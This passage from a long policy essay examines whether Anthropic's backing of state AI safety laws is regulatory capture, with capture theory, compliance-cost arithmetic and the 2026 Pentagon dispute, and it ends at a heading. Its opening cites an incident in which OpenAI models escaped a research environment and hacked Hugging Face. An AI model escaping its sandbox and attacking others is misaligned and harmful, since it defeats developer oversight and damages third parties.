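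Clark's examples showed that AI systems do things their developers did not intend, but not that a catastrophe was likely. Events since then have strengthened his case. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face, as Kahn (2026) recounts in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* OpenAI had no commercial reason to support Anthropic's warnings, so its account of the incident is better evidence than anything Anthropic could have said about itself.

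The case that Anthropic gains from fear rested on incentives. 404 Media, which had little sympathy for Sacks, noted that many critics of the industry agree with him on this point. They think frightening talk about AI makes the companies seem more powerful and valuable, and that the companies use this to shape regulation in their favour.

There was decent evidence that the fear was sincere. Clark and Amodei wrote about the burning boat more than four years before Anthropic existed, and Zeff (2025), in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, thought Clark's worries seemed genuine. But a company can believe all its own warnings and still prefer the rules that suit it. In Yandle's terms, Anthropic would be both a Baptist and a bootlegger. This is the most serious version of the charge, and evidence of sincerity does not answer it.

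Anthropic's best defence on motive is that its position has been expensive. A company that cared only about profit would be unlikely to quarrel with a government that buys its products. Its public statements also fit the charge poorly. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports that Amodei and Altman both softened their warnings about jobs as Anthropic and OpenAI prepared to sell shares in 2026. If fear attracted investors, they had good reason to make the warnings stronger. A cynic could answer that the softening shows companies adjust such warnings to suit their needs.

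The claim about the state bills was the weakest, and the dates contradict it. Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and Anthropic declined to support his original version. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Anthropic first registered to lobby in the state the following month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025).

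Gizmodo found little evidence that Anthropic was behind the state bills. The company nearly tripled its lobbying spending in the second quarter of 2025, but only to $910,000. Anthropic did oppose the freeze on state laws and became a useful ally to Wiener at the end, which gave it some influence but left it well short of being principally responsible for the bills.

In November 2025 Sacks also blamed Open Philanthropy, the funding organisation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, according to Fortune (2025). Open Philanthropy replied that AI had enormous potential but also posed unprecedented risks, and that it supported nonpartisan work to manage them. This accusation is more plausible than the one against Anthropic, because safety groups had campaigned for state laws before Anthropic endorsed one. But any responsibility the funders bear for those laws reduces Anthropic's share.

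Sacks's post named no start-up that a state law had harmed. SB 53 could not have harmed any yet, because it would not take effect until January 2026. He may have meant the cost of preparing for many different state laws at once, which is a real concern for a small company, but Anthropic had endorsed only one of them. Anthropic pointed to SB 53's revenue threshold. In October 2025, neither side offered any economic analysis of whether such thresholds leave room for future competitors.

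### New versions in 2026

By the spring of 2026, super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of Trump were accusing "doomers" of promoting regulation that would favour Anthropic, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

In June, after leaving his White House post, Sacks acknowledged that Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for the government to take a 50% stake in AI companies appealed even to conservatives. He blamed AI chief executives for advertising the technology's risks without explaining its benefits, Fortune (2026) reported. This is hard to reconcile with the charge that Anthropic uses fear as a sophisticated capture strategy, since by Sacks's account talk of risk was building support for partial state ownership of AI companies.

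That same month, Amodei wrote that the most powerful AI might soon resemble nuclear materials, and called for the federal government to have power over the release of frontier models that fail independent safety tests. This proposal is much closer than SB 53 to the licence Altman requested in 2023, so Anthropic's critics had stronger grounds to suspect regulatory capture than when Sacks first raised the charge.

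Eric Miller, an adviser on technology and regulation, made the fullest case in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026). He argued that only rich companies could afford independent testing, and that restrictions on open-source models would push their users towards companies such as Anthropic. Complex compliance rules would have a similar effect, because Anthropic can hire people to follow them and a ten-person start-up cannot. Miller also counted Amodei's support for limits on chip exports as part of the scheme. This is less convincing, because by his own account those limits spurred China to build up its chip industry, a strange result for a company trying to avoid competition.

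In August, the investor Gavin Baker said on the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks co-hosts, that people he trusted had told him Amodei said Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Baker took this as a sign that Anthropic wanted to decide, together with the government, who could use the most powerful AI. Sacks called the remark "hubristic" and repeated the charge of regulatory capture. Sasha de Marigny, Anthropic's communications chief, called the story "complete and utter nonsense", though Sacks later pointed out that Amodei had not denied it himself.

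Baker's evidence was secondhand, and he soon retreated from it. In the post that Amodei answered on 15 August, Baker thanked an Anthropic employee for correcting the record. He said the larger issue was that serious people in Silicon Valley believed the story because it matched Amodei's public messaging. That is a claim about Amodei's reputation, and it doesn't show that the story was true.

Amodei replied that Silicon Valley wrongly treats all regulation as a way of concentrating power. He argued that fair institutions can spread power, just as courts protect vulnerable people better than mobs do. He said Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and so help smaller ones catch up. He cited SB 53 and Anthropic's support for federal tests that are stricter for frontier models than for less advanced ones.

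He also conceded that AI tends to concentrate power, but he attributed this to the vast computation it needs. He wrote that publishing models for anyone to download helps somewhat, but mostly moves power towards whoever owns the most chips.

One item on his list is hard to reconcile with the rest. He supported an idea from Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, for a body like FINRA, the organisation through which the American brokerage industry regulates itself. Brokerages fund FINRA and help govern it. An AI version could be expert and quick, but someone who believes that companies capture their regulators would worry most about one that the leading companies fund and staff.

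Sacks answered that an agency would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that license American drivers and are notorious for their queues. He argued that models would wait in line for approval while China's developers carried on. He wrote that Amodei thought frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", whereas Sacks and his allies thought it "too powerful to centralize".

Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, thought this was a false choice. He pointed out that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000. He conceded that big chains can comply more easily than small ones, but said the public is still better off with food safety laws. The comparison is a good argument against Sacks's claim that any regulator would hobble the industry. It helps Amodei less on concentration, because training a frontier model costs billions of dollars, far more than opening a restaurant.

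Baker also blamed Amodei's warnings for the public's dislike of AI. Amodei blamed a "crisis of trust" that went back decades (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said it would be fairer to criticize companies, including Anthropic, for not yet delivering the benefits they promised.

In September the suspicion appeared on the left. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI might want a slowdown because they were spending so much money. In this account, the companies would benefit from a break in expensive competition, and shutting out small rivals would hardly matter.

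Four days later, Earle (2026) wrote in the New York Post article *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* that some lawmakers saw Anthropic's campaign as a disguised power grab. The article's opening doesn't name any of these lawmakers. The first person it quotes on the point is James Andrew Lewis, a researcher and former diplomat, who said that a company benefits from regulation "because it hinders your competitors". Some unease in Congress is plausible, but the article is weak evidence of how widespread it was.

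In October, safety advocates also attacked Anthropic, saying that a leaked bill it had drafted would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the company would change the bill. Amodei published further proposals on 30 November, which met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

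### From start-ups to concentrated power

In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of harming start-ups. By August 2026 he and Baker were mainly accusing it of wanting to control a technology that everyone would depend on. Andreessen had already warned of a protected group of AI companies in 2023, and Huang's 2025 jibe was close to Baker's story, but this concern had previously been a minor part of the argument.

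Anthropic's growth is the most likely reason. Amodei put its annual revenue rate at $7 billion in October 2025. By August 2026 it was $65 billion, according to a Bloomberg report that Kahn cites, and investors had valued the company at $965 billion. In 2025 Sacks had described five well-matched competitors, which made concentration seem a remote danger, though he warned that this could change. The revenue threshold in SB 53 had also made harm to start-ups hard to prove.

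The newer charge is more important if it is true, but it is harder to test. It depends on who will control AI in ten years, which nobody can know yet, whereas the older charge can be checked by looking up which companies SB 53 covers. Amodei agrees with his critics that AI tends to concentrate power, but they disagree about whether a regulator would restrain the leading companies or protect them.

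### What the charge does to a company's testimony

Anthropic's most useful contribution to the debate on SB 53 was its testimony that a large developer could obey the law and still grow quickly. The capture charge weakens that testimony even if it is true, because a legislator who accepts the charge can treat Anthropic's easy compliance as a reason for suspicion.

A company also has almost no way to clear itself of this charge. Critics can say that it opposes a rule to protect its profits or supports the rule to exclude its rivals. Since they can find self-interest in either position, a legislator learns very little about the rule from the charge.

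Anthropic's accusers also have interests at stake. Gizmodo noted that in July 2025 Craft Ventures, Sacks's firm, had backed Vultron, a start-up that makes AI tools for federal contractors. Vultron's announcement mentioned that the White House's AI adviser had co-founded Craft. Craft said it had sold many of its AI investments, but Sacks was still not disinterested.

The charge also affects people with nothing to gain from Anthropic's success. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, said the charge is essentially that all talk of AI safety is one company's commercial tactic. He called this a convenient line for those who want AI to advance faster. It lets them dismiss an independent researcher's warning as Anthropic's marketing.

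Amodei's October statement shows how well the tactic can work. A week after Sacks attacked an essay about the dangers of AI, Amodei was listing Anthropic's government contracts and citing studies of Claude's political neutrality. Safety groups told Zeff that they saw the allegations from Sacks and from OpenAI's Jason Kwon as an attempt to intimidate critics. It is hard to establish whether the attack also discouraged other developers from supporting safety laws, because companies rarely disclose that they kept quiet to avoid a fight.

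Such attacks can also help their target, as they helped Philip Morris. Democrats may have found Anthropic easier to trust after Trump's AI adviser denounced it.

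## Whether the rules Anthropic backed would shut out competitors

Anthropic's critics mostly argue from its incentives, and outsiders can't observe its motives directly. But they can check the economic claim in the charge of regulatory capture. SB 53 would shut out competitors only if it burdened them much more than it burdened Anthropic. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and the texts specify who has to comply.

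### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler gave capture theory its best-known form in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that an industry acquires regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Companies want favours that only the state can grant, such as subsidies and limits on new competitors, and politicians supply them in return for votes and money.

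Stigler later proposed deducing a policy's real purpose from its effects as a shortcut for detecting capture. On this view, if a safety law helps large companies, that was probably its purpose.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reject this shortcut. Almost every rule leaves somebody better off, so anyone who looks for a winner will find one. They define capture as a process that consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry's interest, through the industry's own intent and action. Someone who alleges it should provide three things:

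1. an account of the public interest that is specific enough for others to prove wrong;
2. evidence that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's;
3. evidence that the industry deliberately sought the change, and did so effectively enough to have plausibly caused much of it.

Carpenter and Moss use a letter from 1892 as an example of weak evidence of regulatory capture. In it, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the railroads could make the commission useful to themselves. Scholars have often quoted the letter as proof that the railroads captured the commission, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what one interested observer expected to happen.

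A recent career move raises a similar problem. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the expert group behind SB 53, now works at Anthropic, according to the list of contributors in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to implementing the law. Dean Ball, who advised on the guide, has gone to OpenAI. Carpenter and Moss mention a telecommunications commissioner who joined a company she had regulated, and they consider regulatory capture in such cases plausible but far from proved. Cuéllar's group also recommended independent evaluation of developers, which SB 53 does not require, so its report is unlikely to have been written to suit the companies.

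Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no rule or a completely new one, from weak capture, where special interests have made the rule worse but it still does more good than harm. So a critic who proves some capture has not shown that the law should be repealed.

### When a costly rule is profitable

The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in a 1983 article, *Raising Rivals' Costs*, why a company might want a rule that costs it money. If the rule costs its rivals more, they have to raise prices or sell less, and the company can then win customers or raise its own prices. The company gains if the extra profit exceeds its own cost of complying, even if no rival goes out of business.

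Kennard (2020), in *The Enemy of My Enemy*, uses this idea to explain why a growing number of companies lobby for climate rules that raise their own production costs. Such rules shift market share towards the companies that can adapt most cheaply. The appendix to *The Enemy of My Enemy* gives a formula for the profit of one company, i, that has a single competitor, j:

profit of i = (α + r/Fⱼ − 2r/Fᵢ)² ÷ 9

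Here α reflects the strength of demand, r is the strictness of the rule, and F is a company's ability to adapt. The rule adds r/F to a company's cost per unit. Company i's added cost counts twice in the formula and its rival's counts once, so the rule raises company i's profit only if its added cost is less than half its rival's.

The table applies the formula with α set at 100. The numbers are invented.

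| Added cost per unit, company i | Added cost per unit, company j | Profit of i | Profit of j |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,111 | 1,111 |
| 2 | 6 | 1,156 | 900 |
| 3 | 6 | 1,111 | 920 |
| 4 | 6 | 1,067 | 940 |

In the last row, company i complies more cheaply than its rival and still loses money. A critic therefore can't establish that a safety law would benefit Anthropic just by showing that Anthropic finds it easy to obey.

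The formula also covers only costs that rise with sales. Writing a safety framework is mostly a fixed cost, about the same for a thousand customers as for a hundred million. It does not raise a rival's cost of serving one more customer, so it gives the rival little reason to raise prices. A fixed cost helps Anthropic mainly if it forces a competitor to close or keeps a new one from starting.

Anthropic's largest competitors are unlikely to close because of such a cost. The California Legislature wrote in SB 53 that the major developers had already made publishing safety frameworks an industry best practice, though some reported too little. A law that requires slightly more than they already do gives Anthropic almost no advantage over OpenAI or Google, and if it shuts anyone out, it will be a smaller company.

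### Who the three laws cover

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois. The think tank generally favours free markets, but the report calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three laws' definitions, requirements and enforcement as nearly identical.

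| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation used in training | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Annual revenue that triggers the main duties | Above $500 million | Above $500 million | Above $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
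| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

California and Illinois count the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share an owner with it. A large company therefore can't escape the main duties by moving its AI laboratory into a small subsidiary. An independent start-up with a large minority investor keeps its exemption unless the investor controls it.

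The audit is the biggest difference between the states. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have access to unredacted safety documents and may not have a financial interest in the developer. The developer must then publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report. Large developers also share the state's cost of running the program. The section on fees does not specify whether larger companies pay more, and equal shares would be the greatest burden for the smallest of these developers.

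A frontier developer below the revenue line still has to publish basic transparency reports and report serious incidents. But the civil penalty sections of SB 53 and the Illinois bill cover only large developers, so a small company that trains a very large model would face no fine under those sections for neglecting these duties.

### One fixed cost at three companies

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic easy, that complying costs $10 million a year for staff, lawyers, documents and an auditor.

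| Company | Annual revenue | Cost of complying | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up below the revenue line | $50 million | Close to zero | Close to 0%; it would be 20% without the exemption |
| Developer just above the line | $510 million | $10 million | 2.0% |
| Large developer | $50 billion | $10 million | 0.02% |

Whatever the true cost is, the developer just above the line pays about a hundred times as large a share of its revenue as the large developer. This is the critics' point about fixed costs. At $1 million a year, the developer just above the line would pay 0.2% of its revenue and could ignore the cost. At $50 million, it would pay almost 10%, which could decide whether it stayed in business.

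The exemption removes the worst case, in which a start-up would lose a fifth of its revenue. It also makes SB 53 a poor way to eliminate small competitors.

The cost of compliance can also be compared with the cost of training, since a company has to train a very large model before the laws cover it. Suppose one chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Reaching 10^26 operations would then take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. Computation is therefore a far greater obstacle to a new frontier developer than the $10 million for compliance, which would add roughly 7% to the cost of that single training run, and less once salaries and failed experiments are included.

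A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the middle company's revenue and a tenth of its assumed compliance cost. Fines for repeated violations could add up, and a company caught lying about safety would lose more than the fine, but the fines alone are too low to drive out a well-funded competitor.

### Where the exemptions could fail

When an exemption is based on a revenue threshold, a developer's costs jump once it crosses the threshold. A developer whose revenue rises from $499 million to $501 million takes in $2 million more but, in the example, incurs $10 million in new costs. It might delay some sales until the next year or sell itself to a larger company that already has a compliance department. An acquisition would make the industry more concentrated, which is what Anthropic's critics fear.

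The cliff matters less to a company that is growing fast, because the same cost is only 1% of revenue once revenue reaches $1 billion. The Illinois law also gives a developer at least 90 days after it first qualifies before the audit requirement applies. Legislators could have removed the cliff by making the duties increase gradually with revenue, and critics could reasonably ask for that. Independent testing is the only duty for which Eric Miller's complaint, that only rich companies can afford it, is convincing. Of the three states, only Illinois requires an outside audit.

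Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, have less to fear from SB 53 than they had from SB 1047, whose shutdown requirement is impossible to meet once other people have copies. SB 53 holds open-weight developers to the same rules as other developers of their size and doesn't require them to monitor every copy.

SB 53 may still embarrass a large developer that releases open-weight models. The developer has to explain in its framework how it reduces catastrophic risk, and it cannot honestly rely on safeguards that users can remove from a downloaded model. But it can still release the model, because SB 53 sets no standard for the framework to meet. In June 2026, Amodei proposed giving the federal government the power to act against frontier models that fail safety tests. That power would be a much greater threat to open-weight developers, who can't recall a model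 after release.

The thresholds could also fall. The California Legislature acknowledges in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that further legislation may then be needed. *Trust but Verify* treats which companies the rules should cover as one of the choices California faces in implementing the law. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

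The department can only make recommendations, and lowering the threshold would require a new law. SB 53 also instructs the department to keep the "large frontier developer" category for well-resourced companies. But the department's recommendations must follow any federal definition that is consistent with SB 53's purposes. If Congress adopted the threshold of 10^25 operations that Sacks objected to, the department might have to recommend it for California too. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* that the European Union already uses 10^25 in its rules for general-purpose models.

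Even an unchanged threshold will cover more companies as computation gets cheaper. If the price of computation halved every two years, the $140 million training run in the example would cost $35 million after four years. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that rules based on a model's characteristics may quickly go out of date, and proposed regulating the large companies that build the most powerful models instead. The state laws partly do this through their revenue test, which exempts small companies from the main duties even if they cross the computing threshold.

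The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that too broad a definition would burden relatively harmless models. Lowering the revenue threshold would be more dangerous for a small developer. At a $50 million threshold, the start-up in the table would be close to facing a 20% charge. A company that wanted to exclude challengers would have good reason to lobby for a lower threshold, so Anthropic's position on the threshold in future bills will be evidence of whether it wants to do so.

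### Fifty states and the start-ups that rent a model

Many critics object more to the combination of laws than to any single one. The Free State Foundation (2026), a think tank that opposes heavy regulation, warns that an AI company could face 51 different laws on the same activity, which would burden start-ups most. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Congress in *AI at a Crossroads* that one or two large states could impose the strictest standard on the whole country.

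These two fears partly conflict. If companies everywhere follow the strictest state's rules, they face one demanding standard instead of 51. George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to do this, much as global companies adopted the EU's privacy rules worldwide. That would be cheaper than keeping separate systems for each state, but it would let Illinois require audits for models that people use in Texas.

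Little of this burden falls on start-ups, since the three frontier laws exempt nearly all of them. The R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion* describes the patchwork of state AI laws as several separate patchworks, including one of laws on algorithmic pricing. A small company that sets prices with AI could struggle with the pricing laws, but SB 53 did not create them. Hayden's *Patchwork or Consensus?* (2026) argues that the states' AI laws have more in common than the word "patchwork" suggests.

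Several critics want a federal law to settle the matter. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that such a law would help consumers and industry only if it overrode the states' rules. Anthropic also prefers a national standard, so on this point the two sides disagree mainly about what it should require and whether states should wait for it.

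The laws could indirectly affect start-ups that build their products on Claude or ChatGPT. Thompson Coburn's *Illinois’s New Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* tells business customers to expect safety disclosures and restrictions on use in their contracts with AI suppliers. It also advises them to examine suppliers' compliance records before buying. Small companies have less time for this.

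The direct cost to customers would be tiny. If the large developer in the example passed its entire $10 million on to customers in proportion to their spending, a start-up that paid it $1 million a year would pay $200 more. A blocked or delayed model would hurt the start-up far more, but none of the three laws requires state approval before a release.

Start-ups also adapt existing models by training them further. A start-up that downloads a huge model and adds a little training should stay outside SB 53. The law counts the computation in both the original training and later modifications, but it defines a frontier developer by the computation that the company itself has used or intends to use. The Illinois definition is less explicit on this point, so a start-up there has more reason to get legal advice.

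### Capture that weakens the rules

Sacks warned of capture through too much regulation, but researchers who study AI policy have worried more about capture through too little. Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for their 2024 paper, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* They asked which outcomes would count as capture, which companies were influencing policy and how.

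The experts mainly worried that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or rules that favoured some goals over others. In 15 of the 17 interviews, they mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems governments discuss. They mentioned advocacy such as lobbying in 13 interviews and influence over academic research in ten. These were the opinions of a small group before SB 53 existed, so they cannot establish that any company captured a law.

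*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI may be especially vulnerable because innovation is rapid, resources are concentrated in a few companies, and those companies know much more than their regulators. Policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn for help to the dominant companies, which have their own interests. California's legislators were in this position when Anthropic assured them that a large developer could easily comply with SB 53.

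Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge take the criticism further in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), arguing that companies can use safety practices such as testing and alignment research to steer regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. SB 53 is open to this objection because each developer decides how demanding its own safety plan is.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 paper, gives another reason to doubt that exclusion is the main danger. The paper opposes a central government regulator for AI, so examples of technology companies using regulation to keep out competitors would support its case. Yet it finds that these companies have been remarkably unlikely to lobby for such barriers in recent decades. It describes pressure on a regulator from professions that AI threatens, such as law and medicine, as a greater concern.

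The history of SB 53 partly meets Carpenter and Moss's standard, but for a different kind of capture from the one Sacks alleged. The standard first requires a measure of the public interest. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, that the laws a legislature has passed can serve as that measure. Those laws can help show whether an agency has ignored its statute, but not whether companies distorted the statute itself.

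The advice of Newsom's expert group is a better measure. In September 2025, Wiener removed the outside audits to address the opposition's concerns, which moved the policy away from that advice and towards what companies wanted.

This looks like weak capture, and the companies that resisted SB 53 are more likely responsible than Anthropic, which endorsed it. The case for capture is incomplete, though, because the audits might have cost more than they were worth, and Wiener may have dropped few provisions that he could have passed. Anthropic also shares some of the blame, since it had pressed for less prescriptive rules in 2024.

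The evidence that Anthropic used SB 53 to exclude competitors is much weaker. The California Legislature's official analysis lists three advocacy groups, Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, as the bill's source. The September changes also reduced the number of developers that had to meet the full requirements, whereas a company trying to exclude competitors would want the requirements to cover more of them.

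### Other reasons to support a safety law

A company can profit from a rule without shutting anyone out. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program examined companies that opposed federal plans to loosen rules on car emissions and methane, and identified a cost advantage over competitors and a better public image as possible motives. Anthropic could also have wanted to bind its rivals to their voluntary promises, prevent a harsher law, or reduce a danger it believes in.

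| Motive | What it predicts | How well it fits Anthropic's record |
|---|---|---|
| Excluding competitors | Low thresholds, licences and no exemption for small companies | Poorly for SB 53; better for its 2026 proposals |
| Binding rivals to their promises | Rules close to what the leading companies already do, with penalties for backsliding | Very well |
| Sincere belief in the danger | Steady support for rules, even at a cost to the company | Well, though it asked California to soften SB 1047 |
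| Reputation with staff and customers | Prominent support for cheap, popular rules | Partly |
| Preventing a harsher law | Support for a mild law, then resistance to anything stricter | Partly in 2025; poorly in 2026 |

The best explanation for Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 is that the bill would bind its rivals. Anthropic gave this reason when it endorsed the bill, and a cautious company is less likely to be undercut if the law makes its rivals keep their promises too.

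This motive is also commercial. It resembles raising rivals' costs, because the law imposes a cost on any competitor that wants to cut back on safety. But it prevents rivals from gaining an advantage by doing less than Anthropic, rather than making them pay for more than Anthropic does. Whether the public benefits depends on whether the promises are worth keeping.

Reputation probably played some part in Anthropic's support for regulation. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, which want a reliable supplier, and it competes for researchers who often care about safety. But Philip Morris had shown that a company can improve its image just by announcing that it supports regulation. A company interested only in its image would not need to negotiate over enforcement details, as Anthropic did in its 2024 letter on SB 1047.

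Clark openly stated the hedging motive when he argued that simple rules now could prevent a harsher reaction later. But if hedging had been Anthropic's main reason, the company should have defended SB 53 as sufficient once it passed. Instead, in June 2026 it asked for much stronger federal powers. Hedging better explains the behavior of a company that accepts disclosure rules but tries to block anything stronger.

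Anthropic could sincerely believe in the rules it backed and also have any of the other motives, so sincerity is hard to isolate. The best evidence of it would be support for a rule that costs Anthropic more than it costs its rivals. Support for SB 53 is not such evidence, because the law cost the leading developers little, and about the same amount each.

The 2026 proposals could be more informative. A rule that let the government stop the release of a dangerous model would expose every developer to possible delays, but a six-month wait would hurt a company with one product and little cash more than it would hurt Anthropic. Someone might support the rule out of sincere fear of a catastrophe or to have fewer competitors, and which details they accepted would help to show their motive. A sincere supporter could accept free government testing for small developers and strict deadlines for decisions,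 because neither would make a dangerous model easier to release, while a company that wanted to exclude competitors would have reason to resist both.

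## Pressure on Anthropic from the government and from safety advocates

At first, Anthropic's support for SB 53 led to little more than a public quarrel with David Sacks. The company came under more pressure in 2026, only some of it related to AI regulation. President Trump banned its products from federal agencies, an export control order cut customers off from two of its most advanced models for more than two weeks, and safety advocates who wanted stricter laws told the public that Anthropic was not a safe company.

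### The dispute with the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. By the summer of 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance, after 18 months of vetting, and the $200 million agreement that Amodei later cited in his reply to Sacks. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, is the fullest account of how the relationship broke down. In it, Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic.

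Anthropic's terms barred the department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a person making the decision. That autumn the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept these two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible.

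The department had a serious argument too. Congress and the president decide what the military may do, and a supplier that adds its own limits gains some control over operations without answering to voters.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems, or might use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

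Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump called Anthropic's staff "Leftwing nut jobs" on social media and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. About 90 minutes later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Anthropic replied that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position.

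The formal letter, which arrived on 4 March, was much narrower than Hegseth's post. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, told customers that the letter affected only those who used Claude as a direct part of their contracts with the department. Government lawyers later conceded in court that contractors could still use Claude for other federal work and for commercial work, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

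The department had relied on two statutes that Anthropic had to challenge in different courts, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains, and the courts disagreed.

| Date in 2026 | Court | What it was reviewing | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court, San Francisco | Trump's ban, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under a 2010 military procurement law | Blocked all three for the time being |
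| 8 April | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. | The designation under a 2018 supply chain security law | Refused to suspend it |
| 27 August | Federal district court, San Francisco | The same three measures as in March | Found them unlawful |
| 25 September | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. | The designation under the 2018 law | Upheld it by 2 votes to 1 |

### Whether the Pentagon retaliated

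The government cited the risk of sabotage as its reason for the designation. Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, wrote the four-page memorandum behind the decision. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a battle, and that the department would be running a "black box" from a hostile supplier. He also wrote that Anthropic had demanded a role in approving operational decisions and had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

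The sabotage argument failed in the San Francisco lawsuit. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot see, alter or shut down a model once the department has installed it, and the government offered nothing to rebut this. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other company's AI model. Its remaining claim was that the department could no longer trust Anthropic, but Lin found that the distrust came mainly from the company's public criticism. She ruled that the measures were retaliation for protected speech.

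The government's own conduct supports her, since officials who really expected sabotage would have been unlikely to negotiate with Anthropic or use its model. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote "I think we are very close here". In April, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it.

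Some evidence supports the other side. Anthropic had spoken publicly about AI safety for years without penalty, and the government acted only after the company refused the contract terms. Michael also said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to their limits. A military commander could fairly describe that as a veto. An Anthropic executive had also asked a software supplier about Claude's role in a military operation, though Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection to it.

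The appeals court in Washington sided with the government. The majority found "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in the department's systems was a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic had argued there too that the designation was unconstitutional, so Lin's finding of retaliation does not settle that question.

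The two rulings conflict less than they appear to. The appeals court decided whether the department could keep Claude out of its own supply chain, and Lin also accepted that the department may choose its suppliers. A government-wide ban and an order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic are much harder to justify as protection against sabotage. Most likely, the two sides genuinely disagreed over a contract, and the administration then made a public example of the company.

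It is far less clear that Anthropic was being punished for supporting AI regulation. In an internal memo of 27 February, later published by the news site The Information, Amodei listed that support among the reasons the department disfavoured Anthropic, along with the company's failure to support Trump and its refusal to drop its limits. But neither Trump nor Hegseth mentioned AI laws in his post. Hegseth did mock Anthropic's "effective altruism", associating the company's stance with a philanthropic movement that has close ties to AI safety.

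Other developers may not make such fine distinctions. A company deciding whether to endorse a safety law would have seen that the administration could turn a disagreement into a federal ban within three days of an ultimatum.

### What the ban cost

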